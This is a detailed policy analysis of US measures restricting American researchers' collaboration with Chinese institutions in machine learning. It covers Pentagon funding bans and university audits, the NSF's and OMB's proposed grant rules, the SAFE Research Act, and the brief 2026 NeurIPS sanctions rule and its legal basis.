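It is unclear whether the list covers the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs research institutes across the country, or only some of its institutes. The entry reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and names ten affiliates, including the Institute of Computing Technology. Selecting affiliates would be odd if the whole academy were listed, but if only the ten are listed, the academy's name is just a heading. Universities describe the entry differently. Illinois tells its researchers that the academy itself is a new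 addition, while the University of Southern California's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* lists the institutes individually. The answer matters for machine learning because the academy's own university, which the list does not name, was among the top contributors to NeurIPS in 2025.

The ban does not cover Tsinghua and Peking, the Chinese universities that publish the most papers at NeurIPS. An American group with a Pentagon grant could lose its funding over a weather forecasting paper written with Shanghai Jiao Tong, but not over a paper on self-training language models written with Tsinghua.

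The Pentagon is looking for military ties rather than strength in AI, which explains the pattern. Kharon's case against Shanghai Jiao Tong rests partly on a laboratory in the materials science school that worked on hypersonic weapons, and its case against Fudan partly on microchips. Neither has much to do with a machine learning group elsewhere on campus. Defenders of whole-university listings reply that under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian universities supply the armed forces with research and trained people. They have a point about people, since graduates can go anywhere, but the same argument would apply to Tsinghua and Peking.

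More universities may follow. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that governments tend to use a power like this first against targets that are easy to justify, and then more widely. The Department of War says it will update the list at least once a year. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing scientific cooperation".

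### The House committee's paper counts

Much of the evidence that Congress has about Pentagon-funded work with China comes from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's report *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or research support and involved a Chinese partner. These papers were connected with more than 300 grants.

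A second investigation, the House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), found about 4,350 such papers for the Energy Department over the same two years. They involved more than 730 awards and contracts.

About 700 Pentagon-linked papers a year would be roughly 1.5 percent of the 45,000 that American and Chinese researchers wrote together in 2022, and the Energy Department's would be about 5 percent. These percentages are only a guide because the figures come from different sources, but they suggest that a ban confined to Pentagon money cannot directly affect most US–China research.

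The committee has given two figures for the Pentagon-linked papers written with institutions in "China's defense research and industrial base". The report gives "over 700", or just over half. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), gives "approximately 800", as does the December release on the Energy Department. A January 2026 release gives "over 700" again. The lower figure is safer, because 800 of 1,400 papers would be 57 percent, not "just over 50%". The Energy Department figure is about 2,200, also about half.

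"Defence-linked" here describes the institution, whatever the paper's subject. The committee applies the term to universities that China's defence science agency helps to administer, such as Sun Yat-sen, a large civilian university in Guangzhou, so even a paper on crop disease written there would presumably count.

The press release also gives a figure of more than $2.5 billion in taxpayer funding. That would be nearly $1.8 million for each of the 1,400 papers, far more than a typical paper costs. The figure is almost certainly the full value of the grants, which also paid for work with no Chinese partner.

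An acknowledgement is a weak basis for any of these totals. It shows that at least one author thought a grant had supported the work or the people doing it, but not that the grant paid for the joint part, that any money went to China, or that the partner learned anything beyond what the paper made public. A doctoral student on an Army stipend who helped a friend in Shanghai with an unrelated paper would still thank the Army in it, and the paper would be counted among the 1,400. The acknowledgement also would not show that the Army had made the award for the purpose of that collaboration, which is the test in Section 238.

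Most of the research was probably also legal. The papers came out before the date the Pentagon uses as the start of its prohibition, and one of the committee's main complaints was that the department still permitted much of this work.

Some cases are more worrying than the totals. A 2024 paper on nanoscale optical devices drew on work funded by the Air Force's research office and had co-authors at China's largest developer of missiles and launch vehicles. The committee also obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership with an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership led China to new materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". A Chinese body has reasons to exaggerate the benefits of its partnerships, but the document is better evidence of harm than a co-author's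 affiliation because it concerns what China did with the knowledge.

The committee lists AI as a sensitive field. The example closest to machine learning is a project on high-stakes decisions in uncertain environments by researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Texas, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. The Navy, the Army and NASA funded it. The committee says the work has immediate applications to cyber warfare. Decision-making under uncertainty is also a standard machine learning topic with uses in medicine, logistics and robotics, so the description does not show how sensitive the project was. Both Chinese universities are now on the Pentagon's list, and the department would need a waiver to fund the same partnership again.

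The committee's criticism of the Pentagon's own management is harder to answer. The committee found that the department did not monitor grants after awarding them, even where it had required safeguards. Its branches did not share their risk assessments of the same researcher, and some of their security offices could not see their own branch's grant records. Without monitoring, published acknowledgements are one of the few ways to discover a collaboration that started after the award. Authors who know this have a reason not to acknowledge the grant, though omitting it can break the grant's terms.

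Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, responded in a memo dated 9 December 2025. According to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), Michael ordered a shared store of risk reviews, work on automated vetting, and damage assessments of selected cases from the committee's reports. He also extended funding restrictions to companies on the separate Section 1260H list.

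### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War announced that it had ordered 30 American institutions to review all their academic, financial and research collaborations with bodies on the Section 1286 list. The reviews also had to cover organisations associated with "rebranded Confucius Institutes", successors to the Chinese-backed language and culture centres that most American campuses had closed. Each institution had to assess whether the ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and draw up plans that included ending problematic partnerships. The institutions had until 31 August to report, and their eligibility for future federal research funding depended on it.

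The department did not publish the names, but an official gave them to a DefenseScoop reporter for *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*. The list includes several leading centres of AI research, such as MIT, Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Illinois, but not Stanford or Carnegie Mellon, which are at least as prominent in the field. It also includes Drake University, Bryant University and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma, none of which is a major centre of defence research. The Confucius Institute part of the order may explain some of these choices. Physics World notes that the Pentagon gave no reasons, and that the administration had already been in dispute with prominent universities over other matters.

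The audit order went well beyond the funding ban in Section 238, which concerns awards for particular joint projects. It covered every tie with a listed institution, including student exchanges and papers written without Pentagon money. In 2024 Congress had declined to make Pentagon funding depend on a university's other contracts with Chinese entities. The department obtained something similar without a new statute by threatening future grants. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026), a law firm's advice to clients, told universities to identify the legal authority for the request before answering it. It also advised against ending relationships automatically and named AI among the fields where further inquiries were likely.

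The named universities mostly left the public response to their associations. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college and university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026), Spreitzer said the council had helped develop the first version of the list during Trump's first term. Most of its members had moved away from research partnerships with those institutions in the following years. Spreitzer worried that the government would now hold universities responsible for partnerships older than the list. That concern applies more strongly to the July additions, because universities had less than six weeks between the listing of Shanghai Jiao Tong and the deadline for reporting their ties there.

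The Pentagon announced on 19 October that all 30 institutions had "fully mitigated" the relationships they found and that the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), an account of the statement by the news site Newsroom America. The department praised seven institutions for acting quickly: Oklahoma State, Penn State, North Carolina at Chapel Hill, South Carolina, Southern California, Texas at Austin and Virginia Tech.

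Others changed the meaning of the number when they repeated it. *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on the CCP press release named after the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, described the actions as "more than 80 collaborations between universities and Chinese entities of concern". But the Pentagon had included precautionary terminations involving bodies that were not on its list, and the list also covers Russia and Iran. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) describes relationships that "have been or will be terminated", so some had not yet ended.

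Even if the count is accurate, 80 terminations at 30 institutions average fewer than three each. That fits Spreitzer's account of universities that had already left most such partnerships, though a two-week search could also have missed many. The published results do not break the actions down by field or type, so the number that concerned AI is unknown. Administrators can find and cancel the signed agreements behind exchanges and joint institutes, but two researchers who share a code repository usually have no agreement to cancel. The audits may therefore have ended formal ties without stopping many of the joint papers.

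It is too early to measure how the July listings affected co-authorship, since papers already under way will keep appearing for a year or more. A fall in papers with Shanghai Jiao Tong would not be enough to measure the effect either, if American groups found new partners at Tsinghua or paid for the same work with company money. A useful study would follow Pentagon-funded researchers over time, comparing those with partners at newly listed universities to those with partners at unlisted Chinese universities.

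To close some of these routes, Moolenaar asked the Pentagon in October to add more institutions and talent programmes to its list. He also urged other federal agencies to stop the researchers they fund from working with bodies on any of the government's restricted lists. He backs the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which Senator Banks introduced in May and which would write that rule into law.

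## The NSF's planned ban and the White House's proposed grant rule

Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China. Congress has kept renewing the ban, called the Wolf Amendment after Representative Frank Wolf, in its yearly spending acts. The ban also covers the White House science office. According to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026), neither may use its appropriations to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless a statute specifically allows it.

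The word "bilaterally" leaves a large gap, because NASA may still join a project in which China is one of a dozen partners. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis that found that the bureaucracy of seeking exceptions "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects". The prosecution of Anming Hu showed that even this narrow rule confused the people it applied to.

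NASA funds little machine learning, so the Wolf Amendment matters here mainly as a model for two much broader measures from 2026. The NSF announced a ban on funded work with listed foreign bodies, and OMB proposed barring all federal award money from supporting work with certain countries. Neither measure was in force in early December 2026.

### From case-by-case review to a ban

Until 2026 the NSF dealt with risky partners one project at a time. Under its TRUST framework (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency), introduced in 2024 and tried first on quantum research, reviewers checked whether the researchers had worrying foreign posts or funding, whether they had failed to disclose any, and whether the work had foreseeable national security uses. If reviewers found a problem, the agency could agree on safeguards with the university and still make the award. Unlike the disclosure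 forms and the Pentagon's list, TRUST covered the content of the research.

On 8 July 2026, NSF gave up this approach for partners on US restricted-party lists. In a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, it said that safeguards were "not sufficient" when a project involved such a partner. The planned policy has four parts.

1. The NSF will not fund an organisation "if the purpose is to conduct research in collaboration with restricted entities" or their employees.
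2. Senior/key personnel, meaning the lead researchers named on the grant, may not collaborate with a listed body or its employees on research that the award pays for.
3. They may not hold any appointment or position with a listed body while the award lasts.
4. They may not receive research support from one while the award lasts.

The first part resembles the Pentagon's funding ban, which also depends on the purpose of the award. The second part goes further because it would also cover a partnership that began after the NSF made the award.

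The last two parts also apply to a researcher's work that the NSF does not fund. Suppose a professor has an NSF grant for computer vision and a research gift from Tencent for an unrelated project on speech. The professor would have to give up one of them. If Tencent provided no support and a private foundation paid for the speech project, the professor could write the same speech paper with a Tencent employee. The policy would therefore allow a substantial joint paper, even though it would forbid an honorary title that is unpaid.

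Doctoral students are rarely senior/key personnel, so most could take a summer internship at a listed company without breaching the bans on posts and support. The internship would be more awkward for their adviser if it led to a joint paper on the funded topic. The NSF also makes universities responsible for finding and dealing with prohibited activities before they spend the money, so a cautious compliance office might well stop the internship.

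Both the university and the senior researchers would have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal. A partner can be added to a list during a five-year award, so a professor who certified honestly might later have to give up a post or a gift.

The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* notes that the NSF has not defined what counts as a prohibited "research collaboration", although a reckless false certification could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. Universities have reacted cautiously. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements*, for example, warns researchers not to assume that "longstanding publication practices remain permissible" and strongly encourages them to consult the institute's security office before starting or continuing any international collaboration.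 As worded, this advice applies to collaborations with any country, including Canada.

### Which AI laboratories the NSF's ban would cover

The NSF's 12 lists include the Entity List, the Section 1260H list and the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List, which bars certain communications products and services from the American market. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) notes that the lists include many Chinese companies.

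The Section 1260H list may matter most for machine learning because it includes Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The list itself does not prohibit joint papers with these companies, but the NSF would prohibit them for work it funds.

The Entity List adds several more AI developers. The Commerce Department put Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek on it in 2019. In 2025 it added Zhipu, which develops large language models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that publishes much of its work. The reasons for these listings vary widely. The department listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek over surveillance in Xinjiang. That is a serious charge, but it has little to do with whether a joint paper on image recognition would leak American know-how.

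The ban would cover only institutions named on 12 lists, so its reach among universities is easy to exaggerate. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), a digest of environmental news, quotes a report that the NSF would ban collaboration with "nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees". Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology have long been on the Entity List. Peking, Zhejiang and Nanjing are not on the Section 1286 list, so the ban would reach their machine learning groups only if those universities were on another of the 12 lists.

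Many professors would still lose their easiest way to work with Chinese companies. They could no longer use federal money for a joint paper with Alibaba, or hold an Alibaba fellowship alongside an NSF grant. They could still download Alibaba's Qwen models and build on them, because using a published model involves no position, support or joint project.

### The White House's proposed rule

Earlier, on 29 May 2026, OMB and nearly 50 grant-making agencies proposed rewriting the rules for all federal grants. Much of the document concerns other matters, including political appointees' review of awards and wider powers to end grants early. One new section, 2 CFR 200.220, would bar recipients from spending federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" that involves what OMB calls a covered foreign country or a covered foreign entity.

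OMB defines a covered foreign country as one that federal law designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defence or intelligence. China qualifies because Commerce Department regulations name it, including Hong Kong, as a foreign adversary.

An organisation is a covered foreign entity if it meets any of these conditions:

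1. a covered country owns or controls it, or it acts on that country's behalf;
2. a federal agency identifies it as an "entity of particular concern" on a list kept under a statute;
3. it has an affiliation with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services.

For universities, the first condition makes this proposal much broader than the NSF's ban, because most Chinese universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, are state institutions. The effect on companies is less certain. Alibaba is privately owned, and the Pentagon based its Section 1260H listing on links to civilian ministries and agencies. The second condition might cover it, since OMB mentions lists kept under the annual defence acts. But the Section 1260H list names "Chinese military companies", while the State Department uses "entity of particular concern" for violent non-state groups, such as Boko Haram, that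 persecute people for their religion. OMB probably meant to include the Pentagon's lists, but its wording does not clearly do so.

The two measures can therefore give different answers about the same partner.

| Partner on a federally funded paper | NSF's planned ban | OMB's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba researcher | Barred | Unclear |
| Tsinghua professor | Allowed unless a list names the university | Barred without an exception |
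| University of Hong Kong professor | Allowed unless a list names the university | Probably barred without an exception |
| Group from ten countries, including one unlisted Chinese state university | Allowed | Barred without an exception |

The last row shows the largest departure from the Wolf Amendment. Machine learning groups sometimes build a dataset or benchmark with dozens of authors from many countries, and one author at Zhejiang University could bring the whole project under OMB's rule. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science, quoted by Zhang, argues that foreign partners in large projects will not all withdraw to accommodate the Americans, so the Americans would have to leave.

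The list of countries is also open-ended. The State Department uses the label "country of particular concern" for governments that severely violate religious freedom, and has applied it to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Cole Donovan of Stand Up for Science, a former White House science official, told Zhang that the clause on national security restrictions could cover even allies, because the Biden administration placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 EU countries. Agencies are unlikely to apply the rule to the Netherlands for that reason, but university lawyers have to advise on the text as written.

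OMB provides two exceptions. An activity is allowed if a statute expressly authorises it, or if the head of the funding agency or a designee finds that it "does not pose a risk to national security and is in the national interest". The second exception requires a finding even for small projects. Few professors would ask their university to seek one from the head of the NSF for a joint paper that would take two people four months.

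### Whether a joint paper counts

The proposal does not define "collaboration" or "activity". In *OMB Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), a guide for people commenting on the rule, the law firm Ropes & Gray asks whether the proposal covers co-authorship, shared data, conference attendance or informal scholarly exchange.

Two people who write a paper together are collaborating in the ordinary sense of the word. If a federal grant pays for the time one of them spends on the paper, it seems natural to say that federal money supports the collaboration. A cautious university would surely read the rule this way.

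The rule can also reasonably be read as not covering co-authorship. It concerns collaboration with a country or an entity, and a professor at Tsinghua who exchanges drafts with a friend in Illinois may not be acting for Tsinghua. The NSF addressed this by extending its ban to a listed body's employees, and Senator Banks's bill does so by including co-authorship in its definition of collaboration. OMB did neither, although its staff could have borrowed the wording.

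OMB says recipients may still collaborate with foreign partners "using non-Federal funds". But the ban also applies to indirect costs, the share of a university's spending on buildings, electricity and administration that it charges to federal grants. Ropes & Gray infer that a collaboration could breach the rule even if it received no direct federal funding.

The proposed rule may still leave room for collaborations funded from other sources. It covers only indirect costs "allocable to such collaborations", and a university could argue that a foundation-funded project paid its own share of the overheads. That argument would be harder to make for a student who writes a paper with a Chinese partner between federally funded tasks, using a computing cluster bought with a federal grant. The legality of such a paper could depend on time records, which seldom settle how costs should be divided.

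The rule would also create practical problems with partners outside universities. Ropes & Gray note that it is often nearly impossible to find out how closely a Chinese company is connected to the state, and that some of these companies have quasi-independent affiliates in Europe or the United States. OMB proposed no transition period for existing projects.

### The freeze and the NSF's revised draft

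OMB wanted the rule to take effect by 1 October 2026, but the Senate added a block on it to a temporary spending bill and passed the bill by 90 votes to 6. The House approved the bill by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The votes are weak evidence of Congress's view of China, because the bill also kept the government open and most of the rule concerns other subjects.

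The block expires with the spending law on 11 December 2026. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, a campaign page still online in early December, says none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. If Congress lets it lapse, OMB can finish the rule but must first consider the public comments. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) puts their number at more than 340,000.

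Ngun (2026) reports in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* that, despite the block, several agencies have already put parts of the unfinished rule into their own policies and award terms, including new restrictions on international collaboration. Ngun works for Stand Up for Science and has campaigned against the rule.

The NSF, one of these agencies, had tied the start of its July ban, planned for fiscal 2027, to a new edition of its general grant guide. When it published the first draft of that edition in June, it said it was seeking to align the guide with OMB's proposal. On 24 August the American Council on Education and 24 other associations urged the NSF to wait until OMB had finished, according to ACE's *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal*.

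The agency largely conceded that point in a revised draft, which it published on 28 October after receiving more than 3,000 comments. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological research societies, thanked the agency for removing the language that aligned the guide with OMB's proposal and for promising to wait for final government-wide rules before making related changes.

The NSF kept restrictions on international partnerships, although it dropped its alignment with OMB and a restriction on paying publication costs. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026), dated 4 December, calls the new proposal "watered-down" but reports that research organisations still expect it to complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

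Both measures rest on the executive branch's general powers over grants. Congress has not barred the NSF from funding work with listed partners or extended the Wolf Amendment to every agency. OMB relies mainly on a law that lets it set financial management policies for the executive branch. Ropes & Gray argues that this law lets OMB direct agencies but not regulate grant recipients directly.

The 1985 directive is a further difficulty, because it allows restrictions on unclassified research only by statute. An agency could reply that it is only choosing what to pay for. That works fairly well for OMB's rule, which doesn't affect other funding. It is less convincing for the NSF's bans on posts and support, because those restrict what a professor may do with somebody else's money.

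### The SAFE Research Act

Congress had considered a harsher ban in 2025. Representative Moolenaar sponsored the SAFE Research Act, which was part of the House's version of the fiscal 2026 defence policy bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", a category that covered institutions in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

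The bill's scope was much clearer than that of OMB's proposal, because it listed co-authorship and the supervision of foreign graduate students among the prohibited ties. It also covered ties from the previous five years, so a professor could have lost eligibility over a paper that broke no rule when it was published. Negotiators dropped the bill from the final act in December 2025.

For machine learning, the SAFE Research Act would have been the most severe of the measures discussed so far. The NSF and OMB would restrict spending on a joint paper, while the act would have made the paper itself a reason to refuse its author any federal grant, even if a company had paid for the work.

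In May 2026, Moolenaar proposed a narrower bill, which Zhang describes as barring researchers who hold a federal grant from working with any entity on a restricted-party list. The NSF's July letter took a similar list-based approach to its own grants. Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026) reports in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, that the day after the letter, Moolenaar called its prohibition clear and said other agencies should follow the example.

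### Whether joint research helps or harms the United States

These measures reflect a broader disagreement about how open American science should be to China. Experts debated the question in *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, an exchange Brookings published in November 2026.

The simplest argument for the bans is that it seems strange for the government to pay Americans to work with a company or university it has decided is a security risk. No professor has a right to a grant for a particular partnership. A common rule across agencies would also close a gap, since a professor barred from working with a Chinese partner on a Pentagon grant can often do so on an NSF grant.

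Supporters also argue that a partner learns more from joint work than from the published paper. According to R&D World, the FBI's concerns about Chinese talent programmes include access to "pre-publication data and methods". In machine learning, this could mean unreleased code, failed training runs and the small adjustments that made the final run work. A co-author gets all of this months before anyone else, and some of it is never published.

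Clear rules are also easier to enforce, because anyone can check a name against a list. A TRUST review requires officials to judge from a proposal how research might be used, before the work is done. If the NSF monitors its grants as little as the House committee found that the Pentagon did, a safeguard agreed at the start may have little effect two years later.

Chinese officials and American critics object that the government made most of the lists for other purposes. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) argues that the Section 1260H list mainly keeps companies out of American military supply chains and does not prohibit civilian research. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an obvious interest, but its account of the list is broadly right. A funder may use a list for a new purpose, but it should have some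 reason to think that the list identifies the partners who would misuse research. The grounds for listing Alibaba or SenseTime do not provide one.

Working scientists emphasise what they learn from China. The physicist Steven Kivelson wrote a recent paper on quantum spin liquids, an unusual state of matter, using computing resources provided by collaborators in China, some of them former students. He also planned to attend a conference in Beijing to hear about experiments "that I wouldn't know about otherwise", according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the SAFE Research Act. If the collaborators in China worked for a listed body, the computing time might count as research support, which an NSF grant holder would have to refuse.

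Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, told R&D World that a large body of work shows that losing a collaborator "permanently hurts" a researcher's productivity. The losses among American life scientists with Chinese co-authors after 2018 were smaller and mainly in citations.

According to Hu Dingkun's summary, the Quincy Institute objects that the restrictions do not achieve their aim. China continued to rise in measures of scientific quality and influence while joint papers declined. This is good evidence that China can advance without American co-authors, but it does not show that the restrictions made no difference, because China might have advanced even faster with those co-authors.

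Both sides can use the finding that joint US–China AI papers have more impact than either country's own work. Critics of the bans see a benefit that the United States would lose. A security official can reply that China would lose it too, and that relative gains matter most in a rivalry. The co-authorship studies do not measure which country gains more, so they cannot settle the dispute between people who care about total progress and people who care about the American lead.

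The critics have the better argument when it comes to most published machine learning research. The results are usually public within days of completion, Chinese groups are strong enough to reproduce them, and American researchers already rely on Chinese models. The case for a ban is much stronger when the partner is a missile developer or a military academy, because even a little unpublished know-how could matter and the American side has less to gain. The NSF's lists include both these partners and less sensitive ones, and OMB's rule would add nearly every state university in China.

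Tam Dao, who runs research security at Rice University, takes a middle position. Dao told Physics Today, in *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, that international collaboration "is critical to research success" and that scrutiny is meant to make it transparent, ethical and mutually beneficial. Dao's office tries to identify problems early and advise researchers before anything goes wrong. This approach resembles TRUST and the project-by-project review that the JASON panel recommended to the NSF in 2024.

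Some warnings about the new measures go too far. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports critics' fears that OMB's rule could bring a "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' scientists. That might be roughly true of a field such as particle physics, where governments fund almost all the research, but companies fund much of the research in machine learning. Neither the NSF's ban nor OMB's rule would stop a Google employee who works on no federal award from writing a paper with a professor at Tsinghua.

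## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

A Google employee and a Tsinghua professor who write a paper without federal money would probably still submit it to a conference such as NeurIPS, which a Californian non-profit foundation runs under US law. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published a handbook for that year's authors and reviewers that contained a sanctions rule much broader than the law required. For four days NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, seemed to have shut out Huawei and dozens of other Chinese organisations.

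### Four days in March

The foundation wrote in the handbook that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions", according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis that reproduces the clause. The foundation did not define a sanctioned institution, but it linked to a tool for searching several lists at once, run by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

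One of them is the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list, which restricts only securities trading and includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. A Huawei researcher who searched for the company would have found it there and reasonably concluded that NeurIPS would refuse the paper. The Wire China took the ban to cover collaborators too. On that reading, one Huawei co-author would have disqualified a paper even if the other three were at Stanford.

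Journalists disagreed about which list applied. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) named the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, while Yicai Global (2026) named the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) mentioned Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology among the sanctioned institutions. Both are on the Entity List, which the Treasury's tool does not search. But the foundation had also referred to "trade restrictions", so researchers at Beihang had some reason to worry.

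The China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society of computer scientists, responded on 25 March. Zhan Yuan (詹媛, 2026) reports in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* that CCF called on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. CCF said it would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake.

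Reviewers had begun to refuse to serve by 26 March. Two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Outside China, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, a NeurIPS reviewer since 2020, declined to review. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no tie to a listed institution, also refused and called the policy absurd.

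The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, condemned NeurIPS on 26 March. The next morning, it stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the 2026 conference and said that papers accepted there would not count as representative work in applications for CAST projects.

Later on 27 March the organisers reversed the rule and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to restrict anyone beyond its legal obligations. Baptista reported for Reuters that the reversal came soon after CAST's announcement. CAST was probably less decisive than that timing suggests, because the organisers had already posted a first, vaguer response on 26 March, before CAST withdrew any money. By then they also faced the CCF boycott and refusals from their own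 reviewers. The miscommunication may well explain how the clause got into the handbook, but the protests more likely explain why the organisers corrected it in four days.

### What the revised rule covers

Under the new version, *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses submissions only from Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and from anyone the organisers reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It expressly welcomes institutions on the Treasury's other lists, so Huawei and SMIC can submit. This text was still on the conference's website in September. It attributes the SDN list to the State Department, although the Treasury keeps it.

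The SDN list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Tang, so the remaining ban is relevant to China even though The Wire China describes the list as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Probably few of these entities employ machine learning researchers, and Caixin Global found no Chinese university among them. But the Treasury can add one at any time, and NeurIPS would then have to refuse its authors regardless of their research topic or funding.

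The current NeurIPS handbook forbids adding or removing authors after the submission deadline (NeurIPS, 2026). If the Treasury added a co-author's employer to its sanctions list in July, the other authors could not solve the problem by removing that co-author. The organisers would have to make an exception or refuse the whole paper.

An author could easily hide an affiliation with a sanctioned employer, but would risk having the paper rejected without review. NeurIPS requires authors to keep their public profiles up to date, including part-time consulting and sabbaticals. It wrote that requirement to catch conflicts of interest, but the profiles would also help anyone checking for sanctioned employers.

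### Whether peer review is a "service"

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreign people and organisations during a declared emergency. The Treasury uses it for most of its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) programmes. A US person, which includes a foundation incorporated in California, may not deal with an SDN or provide it with services, even free of charge. The Entity List's licence rule instead covers exports, and reviewing a listed company's paper normally involves no controlled export.

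Congress limited the sanctions power in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which exempts "information or informational materials". Buying an Iranian journal is therefore lawful. Peer review is a harder case, because reviewers and editors help improve a paper before it is final.

The Treasury took a strict view at first. In a September 2003 letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional society and journal publisher, OFAC treated reordering sentences and correcting grammar as a prohibited service if the author lived in a sanctioned country. An American editor would have needed a licence to make these changes to an Iranian engineer's paper. Howard Berman, the congressman who wrote the amendment, told OFAC in a letter that this was "patently absurd".

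OFAC changed its position on 2 April 2004. It decided that the exemption covered IEEE's whole process of peer review, editing and publishing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004). The American Historical Association described the decision more cautiously. It understood OFAC to allow limited peer review under certain conditions, and copy editing that did not substantively alter or enhance the work.

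PEN America's *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* objected that other publishers, with different procedures, still had no assurance. It also criticised OFAC for continuing to prohibit "collaborative interaction" between a publisher and a foreign author. On that view, an American who helped write a sanctioned author's paper was at greater legal risk than one who reviewed it.

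OFAC (2004) gives NeurIPS only limited support because it concerned authors who lived in sanctioned countries, such as an engineer at a university in Tehran, whereas an SDN is a person or body the Treasury has named individually. The Berman Amendment limits the same statute in both situations, so NeurIPS has a good argument that it could review an SDN's paper, but no court has ruled on that argument.

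A more recent dispute did involve SDNs: the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a New York non-profit, wanted sanctioned Lebanese politicians to speak at a conference. Reason reports that in 2022 OFAC said giving them a platform was a prohibited service. The non-profit sued, and in a November 2024 settlement OFAC accepted that the speakers could take part.

Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation* lists the conditions attached to that answer. There could be no financial transactions, no travel, lodging or anything else of value, and no specialised training or assistance to or from the speakers. The organisers also could not hold the event on behalf of a sanctioned person. NeurIPS charges for registration, and its reviewers give authors detailed technical criticism, which OFAC might regard as specialised assistance. OFAC's answer also concerned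 political dialogue, which is not the purpose of a machine learning conference.

NeurIPS therefore goes further than the law clearly does when it tells authors that reviewing an SDN's work is "strictly prohibited". Its caution is understandable, because a mistake could expose the foundation to penalties and it would gain little by testing the law over a handful of papers. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

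### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

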